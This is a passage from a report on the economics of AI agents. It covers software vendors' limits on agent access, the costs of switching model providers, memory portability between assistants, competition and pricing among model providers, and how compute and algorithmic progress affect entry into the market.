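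Server load is also a real problem. Automated traffic to some SAP products grew so sharply that SAP had to slow some customers down to protect others. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* reports that, according to Klein, SAP has to throttle an API when "millions of calls" arrive. A limit on requests would solve this regardless of whose agent sent them, so load justifies caps and perhaps fees, but it doesn't explain why SAP's policy treats Joule differently.

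Vendors seldom cite lost revenue as a reason for restricting agents. Perplexity said Amazon was suppressing a rival that undermines Amazon's advertising and its attempts to sell shoppers more. Sponsored listings are of no use to an agent told to buy the cheapest batteries. Business software vendors lose revenue when agents reduce the number of user licences their customers need. Vendors may also worry about liability, since a customer whose agent orders thirty of something instead of three will probably ask the shop for a refund. SAP deals with a similar worry by making customers responsible for the security of outside MCP servers.

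Boulos (2025) argues in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that people need agents that act for them, because platforms already use AI to influence what people see and pay. He proposes a legal right for people to access their own data and the systems they depend on, using any tool they choose. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which makes agent tools. Perplexity likewise argued that its agent acts no differently from a person with a browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026).

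That comparison is convincing when the agent does something its user could have done by hand, such as buying one item or correcting one commission. It is less convincing when an agent copies ten years of a company's chat messages, most of which other people wrote. Goldman points out that site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more than they need. Even a guaranteed right of access would not settle what a vendor may charge for heavy use.

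### Which vendors can hold the line

Customers' ability to leave limits what a vendor can charge for agents. Suppose the payroll vendor has cut its price to $100,000 a year to keep the firm, while the rival still charges $84,000. Switching would cost $60,000 with an agent's help and save $48,000 over three years, so the firm stays. If the vendor then adds agent fees of more than $4,000 a year, switching becomes cheaper than staying.

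A vendor gains much more from refusing bulk exports than from banning agents. Without an export, moving the firm's payroll records might cost $50,000 again instead of $10,000. The whole move would then cost $100,000, and the vendor could charge up to about $17,300 a year in agent fees. A customer should therefore get the right to export in writing before negotiating the price of API calls.

SAP and Workday are in the strongest position to control agents' access because their customers keep payroll and accounts with them, sign negotiated contracts and need months to leave. Both vendors can route high-volume agents through their own gateways and charge for the traffic, although customer protests probably helped push SAP towards more open access. Salesforce and ServiceNow can probably charge too, but a fee gives customers a reason to compare them with rivals, especially in customer service.

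Slack can keep companies like Glean from building an index, but it will struggle to stop customers from building their own unless it breaks its promise about internal apps. Small vendors have little reason to block agents and may welcome easy connections.

Consumer sites have the weakest legal position against an agent in the shopper's own browser, at least in the western states. They can close the accounts of people who use one, but then they lose the sale. Amazon can afford to lose sales better than most shops, and Boulos reports that it also blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. For low-volume work on a user's own screen, Marro and Torr are close to right that vendors can't keep agents out. For bulk data and thousands of requests a day, vendors still decide whether agents may connect and at what price.

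## What ties a customer to one model provider

A firm that gets its agent past the software vendors still depends on the agent's model provider. Suppose the 1,000-person firm pays a provider $120,000 a year for the model that runs its refund agent, and a rival releases an equally good model at a lower price. An engineer could switch models in a minute by changing one setting in the agent's code, but it would be expensive to redo what the firm has built and agreed around the old model.

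### What the firm has to redo

The table gives illustrative costs for the refund agent, assuming an engineer costs the firm $4,000 a week. The last column covers moving to a newer model from the same provider, which the firm must do anyway once the provider retires the old one.

| Part | What carries over to a rival's model | Moving to a rival | Upgrading with the same provider |
|---|---|---|---|
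| Prompts | The refund rules, but only some of the wording | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Tool definitions | Nearly everything, if the tools use MCP | $2,000 | $0 |
| Tests | The test cases, but not the results | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Fine-tuning | The training examples, but not the tuned model | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Stored memory | The text, if the firm can export it | $4,000 | $0 |
| Security approval | Some of the evidence | $4,000 | $1,000 |
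| Committed spending | Nothing | $6,000 | $0 |
| Staff habits | Most of them, if staff rarely deal with the model directly | $2,000 | $0 |
| Total | | $40,000 | $20,000 |

If the provider is about to retire the old model, the firm will spend $20,000 even if it stays. Leaving would cost another $20,000, about two months of fees. A rival that charged 20% less would save the firm $24,000 in a year, enough to justify leaving at that point. While the firm can still keep the old model, leaving costs the full $40,000, which is more than a year's saving.

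Engineers adjust a prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each request, until the model stops making particular mistakes, but another model makes different ones. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for one model on chess puzzles and gave them unchanged to other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairs of models and fell in 16. In a similar trial on reasoning tasks in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for a DeepSeek model usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the untuned prompts.

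*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test of 400 questions. Prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. They also changed little of the new model's behaviour, since it gave the same answer with and without them about 90% of the time. The firm can copy its refund rules into the new model's prompt, but it can't expect the new model to behave like the old one.

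Providers use their own formats for calls to tools such as "update commission", so switching providers requires some adapter work. MCP removes much of this work, since the payroll application's MCP server stays the same whichever model calls it. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* points out that the programs that connect to MCP servers still handle logins and model selection in partly provider-specific ways.

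For the refund agent, the tests might be several hundred old complaints with the correct outcome for each. These remain valid under any model, but the firm has to run them again and have someone read the failures. A firm that never wrote tests has to write them now or find out from its customers what the new model gets wrong. Once the tests exist, each later change of model takes less work.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a firm's own examples, and the result does not carry over to other models. PayPal fine-tuned a smaller model for its shopping agent, which improved accuracy but not enough, according to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026). PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work with each new model. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can at least keep the tuned version for as long as it likes.

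An agent might store a note that a particular customer disputes every invoice. If the firm keeps such notes in its own database, a new model can read them immediately. If the provider stores them, the firm has to export them and rebuild the index the agent uses to search them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* describes prompt caching, a discount on text the provider has already processed, as another way to retain customers. That tie looks weaker, because a rival that offers caching can cache the same text after processing it once.

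The refund agent reads customer and payroll data, so security staff must examine how the new provider handles it. In banking and pharmaceuticals, changing models can also trigger new validation and audits, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*. The firm may avoid some of this work if it rents its models through Amazon or Microsoft, whose clouds, as Fideres notes, resell models from several developers.

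Committed spending is a promise to buy a minimum amount in return for a discount. In the table, the firm leaves near the end of its contract with $6,000 unspent. If it left halfway through the year, it could forfeit $60,000, more than all the other parts together. This tie is the easiest to avoid, since the firm can wait for the contract to end or promise less when it signs.

Staff habits matter little for the refund agent because support staff see the same ticketing application whichever model runs behind it. They matter much more for a coding agent that 100 developers use all day. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* lists acquired skills and adapted development processes among the costs of leaving an AI provider, and a firm can't export either.

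Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the online file storage and document management company Box, told Marshall that the choice of harness affects results more than the choice among leading models. Box therefore tests harnesses and models in combination. This is a practical reason to follow Nadella's advice and keep the harness separate from the model, since a firm that rents both from one provider may have to replace both if it switches.

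### How long model changes take

Three surveys from 2026 asked firms about such changes: VentureBeat's, reported by Marshall; Zapier's, reported by Flanigan (2026) in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*; and one from the IBM Institute for Business Value.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, October | People who work on AI for firms with at least 100 staff | Whether the firm had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it | 47% had; of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% more than a month and 13% almost none |
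| Zapier, January–February | 542 American executives and decision-makers whose firms pay for AI | How long a change of AI vendor would take, and how past attempts had gone | 89% expected four weeks or less; 66% had tried, and 42% of those called it smooth |
| IBM, February–April | 1,000 senior executives in 17 industries, mostly at large firms | How hard it would be to switch the main AI vendor or model today | 71% said difficult |

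In a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site that also runs conferences for people who buy and build AI systems, 55% of respondents who had changed models said the new one worked at least as well as the old. The other 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes the samples in VentureBeat's June surveys as self-selected.

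The samples are also small. In the August survey, 162 firms named a main platform for their agents (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If October's survey was about that size, about 75 respondents had changed models, and the results for them could be off by ten points either way. Even with that margin of error, a clear majority needed weeks to switch.

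VentureBeat's question also covers firms that moved to a newer model from the same provider, and these are probably the majority. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded with a vendor they already used. Since firms that stay with their provider also face the weeks of rework, those weeks overstate how closely customers are tied to a provider. On the other hand, firms that expected a lot of trouble may never have tried to leave, and the survey doesn't measure how hard leaving would have been for them.

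Zapier's own figures weaken its claim of a gap between confidence and experience. It bases that claim on the 58% of those who had tried to migrate who said the attempt failed or took far more effort than expected. But if 89% of the sample expected a move to take no more than four weeks and 66% had already tried one, at least 55% belong to both groups. So at least five in six of the firms with experience still expected to finish within four weeks, which is possible even if the migration is difficult. Zapier also sells the remedy it recommends, a software layer between applications and models.

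IBM has a similar interest, since its report recommends hybrid computing and mainframes, both of which it sells. The report's findings are much gloomier than those of the other two. Of the executives surveyed, 57% said that replacing a core model would require significant decoupling or a complete rebuild, and 56% said that moving core AI systems and applications to another vendor would take at least six months. On average, they expected to need 145 days just to move their AI data.

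These answers are more consistent with VentureBeat's than they seem, because IBM asked about a larger job. VentureBeat's respondents kept the application and changed the model inside it, whereas the AI vendor in IBM's question may also host the data and the application. Switching takes weeks for a firm that buys only the model, but may take half a year for one that buys the whole system.

### Routers and shared formats

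A router is software that sends each request to one of several models. It is often part of a gateway, which sits between a firm's applications and the model providers, so engineers can switch providers without changing the applications. Sri Lanka Telecom built a gateway after frequent changes by large cloud companies forced it to keep reworking its AI systems, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value.

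Saving money is another reason for firms to use routers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites FrugalGPT, a research system that matched the best model's quality at up to 98% lower cost. It uses a cascade of models, in which a cheap model answers first and the request goes to a more expensive one only if the answer looks unreliable. Adobe's marketing agent instead uses a cheap model to select the relevant context for a larger one.

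A router makes switching models trivial, but the firm still has to check that the new model's answers are good enough. Varun Talwar, co-founder of Tetrate, which sells a router with an automatic mode, told a VentureBeat conference that the product isn't yet "fully there" at matching models to tasks. His customers try it with one team and extend it only if answers stay as good and costs fall. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said he would happily let a small model finish a coding challenge that a larger one had started, but in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

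A firm that wants to be able to move its refund agent overnight must therefore keep prompts and tests ready for a second model. In IBM's survey, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% cost increase to keep several AI vendors. For the refund agent, that increase would be $24,000 a year to avoid a switching cost of $20,000 to $40,000. This makes sense only if the second model also saves money on easy requests or keeps the agent running during an outage.

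Shared protocols further reduce the work of switching models. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes models more interchangeable. They worry more about context, the accumulated data on users and projects that makes an assistant useful. In their account, more use produces more context, which improves the answers and attracts more users, and customers stay with the provider that holds their context.

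That argument applies best to individuals, whose preferences may be recorded only in their assistant. Most of the context for the refund agent is in the firm's ticketing, customer-record and payroll applications, where a rival's model can also read it. Because the software vendors hold this data, the firm can change model providers more easily, though it is harder for the firm to leave those vendors.

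Providers also compete by making it easy to switch to them. Codex's tool for importing from Claude Code at first covered only sessions, settings and skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks). According to *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (2026), the July version also accepts imports from Cursor and covers plugins, MCP servers, commands and project memories, which the earlier version did not transfer. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* explains that Codex converts what it can and helps the user with the rest. OpenAI also accepts plugins written for Claude Code, although it doesn't yet support MCP servers that run only on the user's own computer.

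Developers can avoid most of this conversion by keeping instructions in plain files that several agents read. *I made project memory portable between Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes such an arrangement. The two agents look for different file names by default, so developers may have to change a setting in one of them.

### Moving memory between assistants

Chat assistants offer more limited portability. The table is based on *Claude vs ChatGPT vs Gemini Memory* (2026), a mid-2026 comparison by MemoryPlugin, which sells a memory tool that several assistants can share.

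| Assistant | What a user can bring in | How a user can take memory out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nothing | No dedicated export |
| Claude | Memory from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Grok | Copy it by hand, or use the general account export |
| Gemini | Memory and chat history from ChatGPT or Claude | Google's general export service |

Users can get around ChatGPT's lack of a memory export by asking ChatGPT to write out what it remembers. Claude's import tool relies on this method: the user pastes a prompt from Anthropic into the old assistant, then copies the reply into Claude (*Import and export your memory from Claude*). The user can't easily check whether the reply is complete. Even the memory summary that ChatGPT displays may leave out part of what the system has stored. The import also doesn't include anything the user tells the old assistant afterward.

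Firms get less help than individuals in moving their data between assistants. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* excludes work and school accounts, and all users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. On Claude's business plans, members can export their own chats only if an owner allows it, and the export omits the contents of files they uploaded. An employee who has spent a year working with one assistant may therefore be harder to move to another provider than the refund agent, whose memory the firm can keep in its own database from the start.

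### Whether agents can remove this lock-in too

Switching model providers can mean rewriting prompts, adapting tool calls and rerunning tests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that agents will remove the part of lock-in that comes from this migration labour. Klotz considers a firm less locked in to an AI provider than to an application, because several providers offer comparable models and the firm's code remains portable.

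Researchers have already automated part of the work of adapting prompts to a new model. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) presents a method that revises the prompt written for the old model to suit the new one. The method uses the new model's mistakes, but it also records what the prompt gets right and tries to preserve it, because an optimiser shown only mistakes can overwrite instructions that were working.

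If an agent cut the engineering work in the refund example by three quarters, that work would cost $7,000 instead of $28,000, and the whole move would cost $19,000. The other $12,000 would go on security approval, committed spending and staff habits, which agents barely affect. The provider's contract would then matter more than its technology. 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechTarget article, relays experts' advice to negotiate exit terms before an AI system goes live, including how the firm gets its data back, how it hands over the work, and how much notice it gets before a model is retired.

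Switching models is also easier to reverse than switching payroll applications. The firm can run both models on the same complaints for a month, let only the old one issue refunds, and compare the results. If the new model disappoints, the firm can return to the old one for as long as the provider offers it. Some of VentureBeat's respondents went back in this way. This counts as a failure in the survey, but it costs far less than a failed payroll migration.

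An agent can improve a prompt only if it has a test to check the results against, and good tests are harder to write for judgments than for payroll totals. Two managers may disagree about whether a customer deserved a refund, so people have to read a sample of the new model's decisions.

Agents may also create ties to a provider while they remove others. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) warns that generated code may include services specific to one provider before developers have chosen any. A firm that asks a coding agent to make its system portable should check which services the new code calls. Fideres treats the net effect on lock-in as an open question.

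Moving an AI system is harder than moving ordinary cloud software, which often requires only a data export, according to 商傳媒's summary of a TechTarget article. Systems of record are an exception because they can be harder to move than an AI model. In the earlier example, moving payroll cost $150,000 without an agent and $60,000 with one, while moving the refund agent's model cost $40,000 and $19,000 respectively. Fideres says firms rarely abandon SAP's software because they would have to redo years of customisation, integration and training. Dalton Gouws, group IT director at VWG UK, told IBM that his company accepts long-term relationships for applications, but at the model layer "we deliberately preserve optionality".

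Model changes are much more frequent, though, because a new best model appears every few months. If the firm upgraded its refund agent three times a year at $20,000 per upgrade, it would spend half as much on rework as on model fees, which may be why many firms skip releases. Over a few years, the rework could cost more than replacing the payroll application once. But the firm would pay most of that cost whichever provider it chose, so the cost gives the current provider little power to raise its price.

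## How strongly model providers compete

As with software vendors, competition can protect a firm that would find it expensive to leave its model provider, as long as the provider charges everyone the same price and still has many customers to win. The firm with the refund agent is therefore safest while the market is growing quickly and new customers have good alternatives.

### Falling prices and short-lived leaders

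*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed evidence on those alternatives. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and one is also at Amazon. The paper uses prices since July 2023 and usage figures for 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. It also uses records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, of how much individual firms used each model between July 2023 and June 2025.

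The number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, and the number of organisations making them rose from 43 to 85. Almost all the new makers published open-weight models. The number of makers of closed models, whose parameters are kept secret, had stayed at ten since April.

To measure the price of a given capability, Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on an index of eight benchmarks and tracked the cheapest model in each group. The cheapest model in GPT-4's class cost about a thousandth as much after two years. But the average price developers paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because they kept moving to better models.

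Makers of closed models seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. These prices changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models, when weighted by usage. A better model usually launches at the old one's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did when it followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To get better performance for the same price, a customer has to upgrade and rerun its tests. Buying the same closed model through a different cloud doesn't save money either, because the clouds charge almost exactly what the maker charges.

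No provider led OpenRouter for long in 2025. Anthropic had about half of all tokens early in the year, Google had just over 40% by the middle of it, and xAI, the original maker of the Grok models, took share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February.

Some of this turnover is weak evidence of competition between providers, because customers switched models without switching provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the leading OpenAI and Google models barely changed. The shifts in use between Anthropic, Google and xAI are better evidence of competition.

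OpenRouter's customers also differ from ordinary firms. Most are app developers, many of them at young start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of their tokens. Role-play, in which a model acts out a character, accounts for roughly another 15%. These customers chose a service designed to make models easy to swap, so they probably switch far more readily than a bank or an insurer would. OpenRouter is also small, with just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

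In 2026 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a new version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. The new version uses only the OpenRouter data and again finds that the price of a given capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, and that the leader changes frequently. Its abstract no longer mentions price elasticity or firms' use of several models, so the 2025 paper remains the source for both.

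### Cheap models that few firms choose

The 90% figure comes from a comparison of 152 models that controls for their benchmark scores and other features. In one version, being open-weight lowers the logarithm of the price by about 2, so an open-weight model costs e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times as much as a similar closed model, a discount of about 87%.

Customers have mostly passed up this discount. In the 2025 paper's monthly figures, the open-weight share of tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, although the paper's introduction describes the share as consistently below 30%. Nagle and Yue, who used the same marketplace, found that closed models took 80% of tokens and more than 95% of revenue, at about six times the price of open models. These figures are consistent, since a fifth of the tokens sold at a sixth of the price would bring in 4% of the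 revenue.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which a customer used a closed model although an open-weight one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimated that moving this demand to the open-weight models would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $24.8 billion market-wide in 2025. The savings estimate is very uncertain because they scaled it up from a marketplace with 1% of the business. Other methods gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

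The refund agent shows why a firm might decline such a saving. Nagle and Yue put the open-weight discount at 84%, which would cut the firm's $120,000 a year to $19,200 and save $8,400 a month. The firm would recover a $40,000 switching cost in less than five months. But benchmarks don't measure errors on a particular firm's complaints, and the cheaper model might make more of them. If the agent handles 5,000 complaints a month and the cheaper model gets two more in every hundred wrong, the firm has 100 extra mistakes a month. If each costs more than $84 to fix, the firm is better off with the expensive model.

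Service also varies among companies that host the same open-weight models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found large differences in speed, in how much text a request could contain and in how clearly hosts reported errors. Li, He and colleagues work for QingCheng.AI, whose AI Ping service collected the data. Choosing a host for each request cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with buying directly from its maker, but a firm has to do this itself or pay a router to do it. Nagle and Yue add trust in brands and aversion to foreign models as possible reasons, but cannot tell how much each contributes.

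Price matters less than one would expect, even between hosts of the same model. Demirer and colleagues compared such hosts day by day and estimated a price elasticity of −1.11. A host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens but earns only 1% more revenue. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly on price, so customers' own response to price may be even smaller.

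The elasticity measures how customers move between hosts. Demand across the whole market should respond less to price, because some of the tokens a host gains come from other hosts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a general price cut probably wouldn't increase total spending in the short run, though it might over several years as firms find new uses. The estimate also doesn't directly measure how many customers Anthropic would lose by raising the price of Claude, since only Anthropic and its partners can sell it.

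The closer open-weight models follow the leaders, the less the leaders can charge for older abilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general capability. Later figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show longer lags for particular skills: six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. The lag may be growing, or it may always have been longer in these skills. Either way, many companies can probably host a model that does what the best closed model first managed a year ago.

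### How many firms use several models

If firms used several providers at once, each provider would have to defend its share every month. In the Azure records, the proportion of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% by mid-2025. But most firms using several models gave more than 90% of their usage to one. Demirer and colleagues think firms were mostly experimenting with the others, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15% of their usage.

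These figures count models, and OpenAI's were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time. A firm that used several may have bought them all from OpenAI, while a firm that used one on Azure may have used Claude elsewhere. The records therefore can't show how many firms had a second provider.

Payment data give a rough measure of how many businesses use more than one provider. Kharazian reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for some AI product. The first two figures add up to 28.6 percentage points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies. However, a single employee's ChatGPT subscription counts as a payment, and a business with an OpenAI account does not necessarily have a refund agent that is ready to run on OpenAI's models. Both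 data sets suggest that firms keep an alternative supplier available but do most of their work with one.

### Market shares and prices in late 2026

Menlo Ventures' report *2026* (2026) estimates each provider's share of what companies spend on models through APIs. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common summary of such shares, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four providers of equal size.

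| Provider | Share in 2025 | Squared | Share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| Total | 88% | 2,770 | 95% | 4,067 |

The other suppliers together would add at most 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Between those years, the market went from the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized providers to about two and a half. Open-weight models made up 19% of usage in 2026 but only 4% of spending, which implies that closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per unit of usage, close to Nagle and Yue's ratio from a year earlier.

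Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, so its estimate of Anthropic's share needs a second source. Ramp's data also put Anthropic first, but by only four percentage points, and they count customers instead of dollars. They mainly cover American firms that use Ramp's cards and bill payments. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), this sample leans towards technology firms and leaves out large companies that use other payment systems.

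Leading providers can lose share quickly even when the index is high. Google lost more than half of its share in a year. OpenAI lost its lead among Ramp's customers in May 2026, then grew faster than Anthropic in the third quarter after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Kharazian attributed the disappointing adoption of Claude Fable 5 to its price and to data-storage requirements that he said regulators had set. SpaceXAI, which now sells the Grok models, grew fastest in October, when the share of businesses paying it rose 2.2 points to 6.3%. Kharazian expects this growth to put more pressure on the two leaders' prices.

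Anthropic has both raised and lowered the price of its top model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of the previous Opus model, and scored 5.7% higher on a benchmark index. Fable 5.1 kept those prices in September but made reused text cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, a cut of 20%. That is still 60% more than the earlier Opus, although Fable 5.2 is much more capable.

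Suppose the refund agent runs on Fable and uses 750 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month. Ignoring discounts for reused text, the firm would have paid $12,500 a month for Fable 5.1 and would pay $10,000 for Fable 5.2. If the agent then takes on harder complaints and uses 50% more tokens, the bill rises to $15,000, which is more than the firm would have paid for Fable 5.1 despite the lower price per token.

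The largest customers' bills show the same pattern. The top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), and $10,200 in October, according to Kharazian. The median business spent $16.32. Kharazian also found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in October while total AI spending rose slightly. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses used almost 30% more tokens than the month before.

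Model providers compete hardest for a small group of customers. The top 1% of businesses, mostly venture-backed technology and finance companies, bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in Ramp's data. These businesses have the engineers to switch providers and a strong reason to do so. Smaller firms benefit when a provider responds to this pressure by cutting its public price, as Anthropic did in November, but not when it negotiates a discount with one large buyer.

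### Training costs, computing power and talent

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) see fierce competition among the makers of large models but expect scale to push the market towards fewer of them. Training a model is mostly a fixed cost, so a provider with more sales can spread it more thinly. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. A provider that sells 4,000 trillion tokens has to charge $3 per million to break even, while one that sells a tenth as many has to charge $12. The larger provider can undercut the smaller one and still pay for its next model.

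The same model also handles refunds, writes code and translates contracts, so a specialist that enters one of these markets competes with a provider that can spread its training costs over all of them. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip towards a few leaders for these reasons, and that providers could extend their position by combining with computing suppliers or application sellers.

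The accounts support the point about fixed costs. Epoch AI estimates, from projections obtained by The Information, that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Menlo calculates that the industry earned $1.70 in 2026 for every dollar it spent developing models. Growth has made larger budgets affordable: *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August. A newcomer has to find comparable sums before it has any customers.

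A shortage of chips would weaken competition in two ways. A provider whose computers are already full gains nothing from a price cut that attracts more work, and companies that reserved chips early have an advantage over later arrivals, even if those have the money to buy them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though it calls the comparison rough. However, the fall in Ramp's average price in October suggests that any shortage wasn't yet keeping prices up.

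Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI as the five companies with the most computing power at the end of 2025. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

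Yet companies with more computing power didn't always sell more. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, but it led in Menlo's API figures that year and extended its lead in 2026. Model quality matters more than budget size among companies that already spend billions.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Suppose an entrant hires a team as good as a leader's but has a tenth of its computing power for experiments. Its software would improve at 0.1⁰·⁴⁵ ≈ 0.35 of the leader's rate. With a tenth of the researchers as well, it would improve at a tenth of the rate. The exponents are assumptions, but in any model of this kind, a shortage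 of computing power for experiments limits what talented researchers can achieve.

### What better algorithms mean for entry

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that seem to weaken the argument from scale. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods rather than more computing, has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure.

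The word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have needed more. Replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with larger training runs for Fable and Mythos, and guessed that it covers several of the Opus models. Emphasizing algorithms also suits a company that had less computing power than its main rival, although publishing the figure gave competitors information that laboratories usually keep secret.

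If methods improve quickly and spread, followers can catch up cheaply. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $170 million in a year and $28 million in two, but a follower only four months behind would spend about 55% as much as the leader. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the fall is sixtyfold for companies that are catching up, which would reduce that follower's cost to about 26% of the leader's. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few early models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used far more computation than they needed.

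Those savings go to companies that know the better methods. Open-weight developers help spread these methods by publishing models and technical reports, and the short lag between open and closed models suggests that many methods become known. But McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If so, some of its methods are still private, and algorithmic progress protects the leader much as a large stock of chips would. McCandlish also stressed that computing power is still important for research, which agrees with Tadepalli's argument that developing new methods takes many experiments.

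Companies can therefore enter the market much more easily with models a few months behind the frontier than with frontier models. For routine work such as refund handling, several suppliers can already offer an adequate model, so a provider that raised its price too far would give customers a reason to try them. For the hardest coding and research work, where the newest models earn most of their premium, a customer has three or four realistic choices. SpaceXAI's gains show that another company can still join this group, but SpaceXAI is one of the five companies with the most computing power.

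The leaders' own models could widen their lead over entrants. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. In the model Tadepalli uses, a provider whose systems quadrupled its effective research labour would improve its software about 2.1 times as fast with the same computing power. Entrants can pay to use the leaders' released models, so they would get part of this benefit. How far they fall behind would depend on how much better the leaders' unreleased models are, and on whether the leaders' terms allow customers to use the released ones to build a competitor.

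## How the gains are divided between customers, software vendors and model providers

When an agent handles a refund that an employee used to handle, the firm saves money, and the payroll vendor and the model provider can each demand part of the saving. Each one's share depends on its bargaining power, which is determined by what each party would lose by walking away.

### What each side loses by walking away

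Suppose the 1,000-person firm pays $120,000 a year for the model behind its refund agent, and running the model costs the provider $18,000. A rival sells an equally good model for $96,000 a year, and moving to it costs the firm $40,000. If the firm switches, it spends $136,000 in the first year, $16,000 more than if it had stayed. The provider loses more than that, $102,000 in profit.

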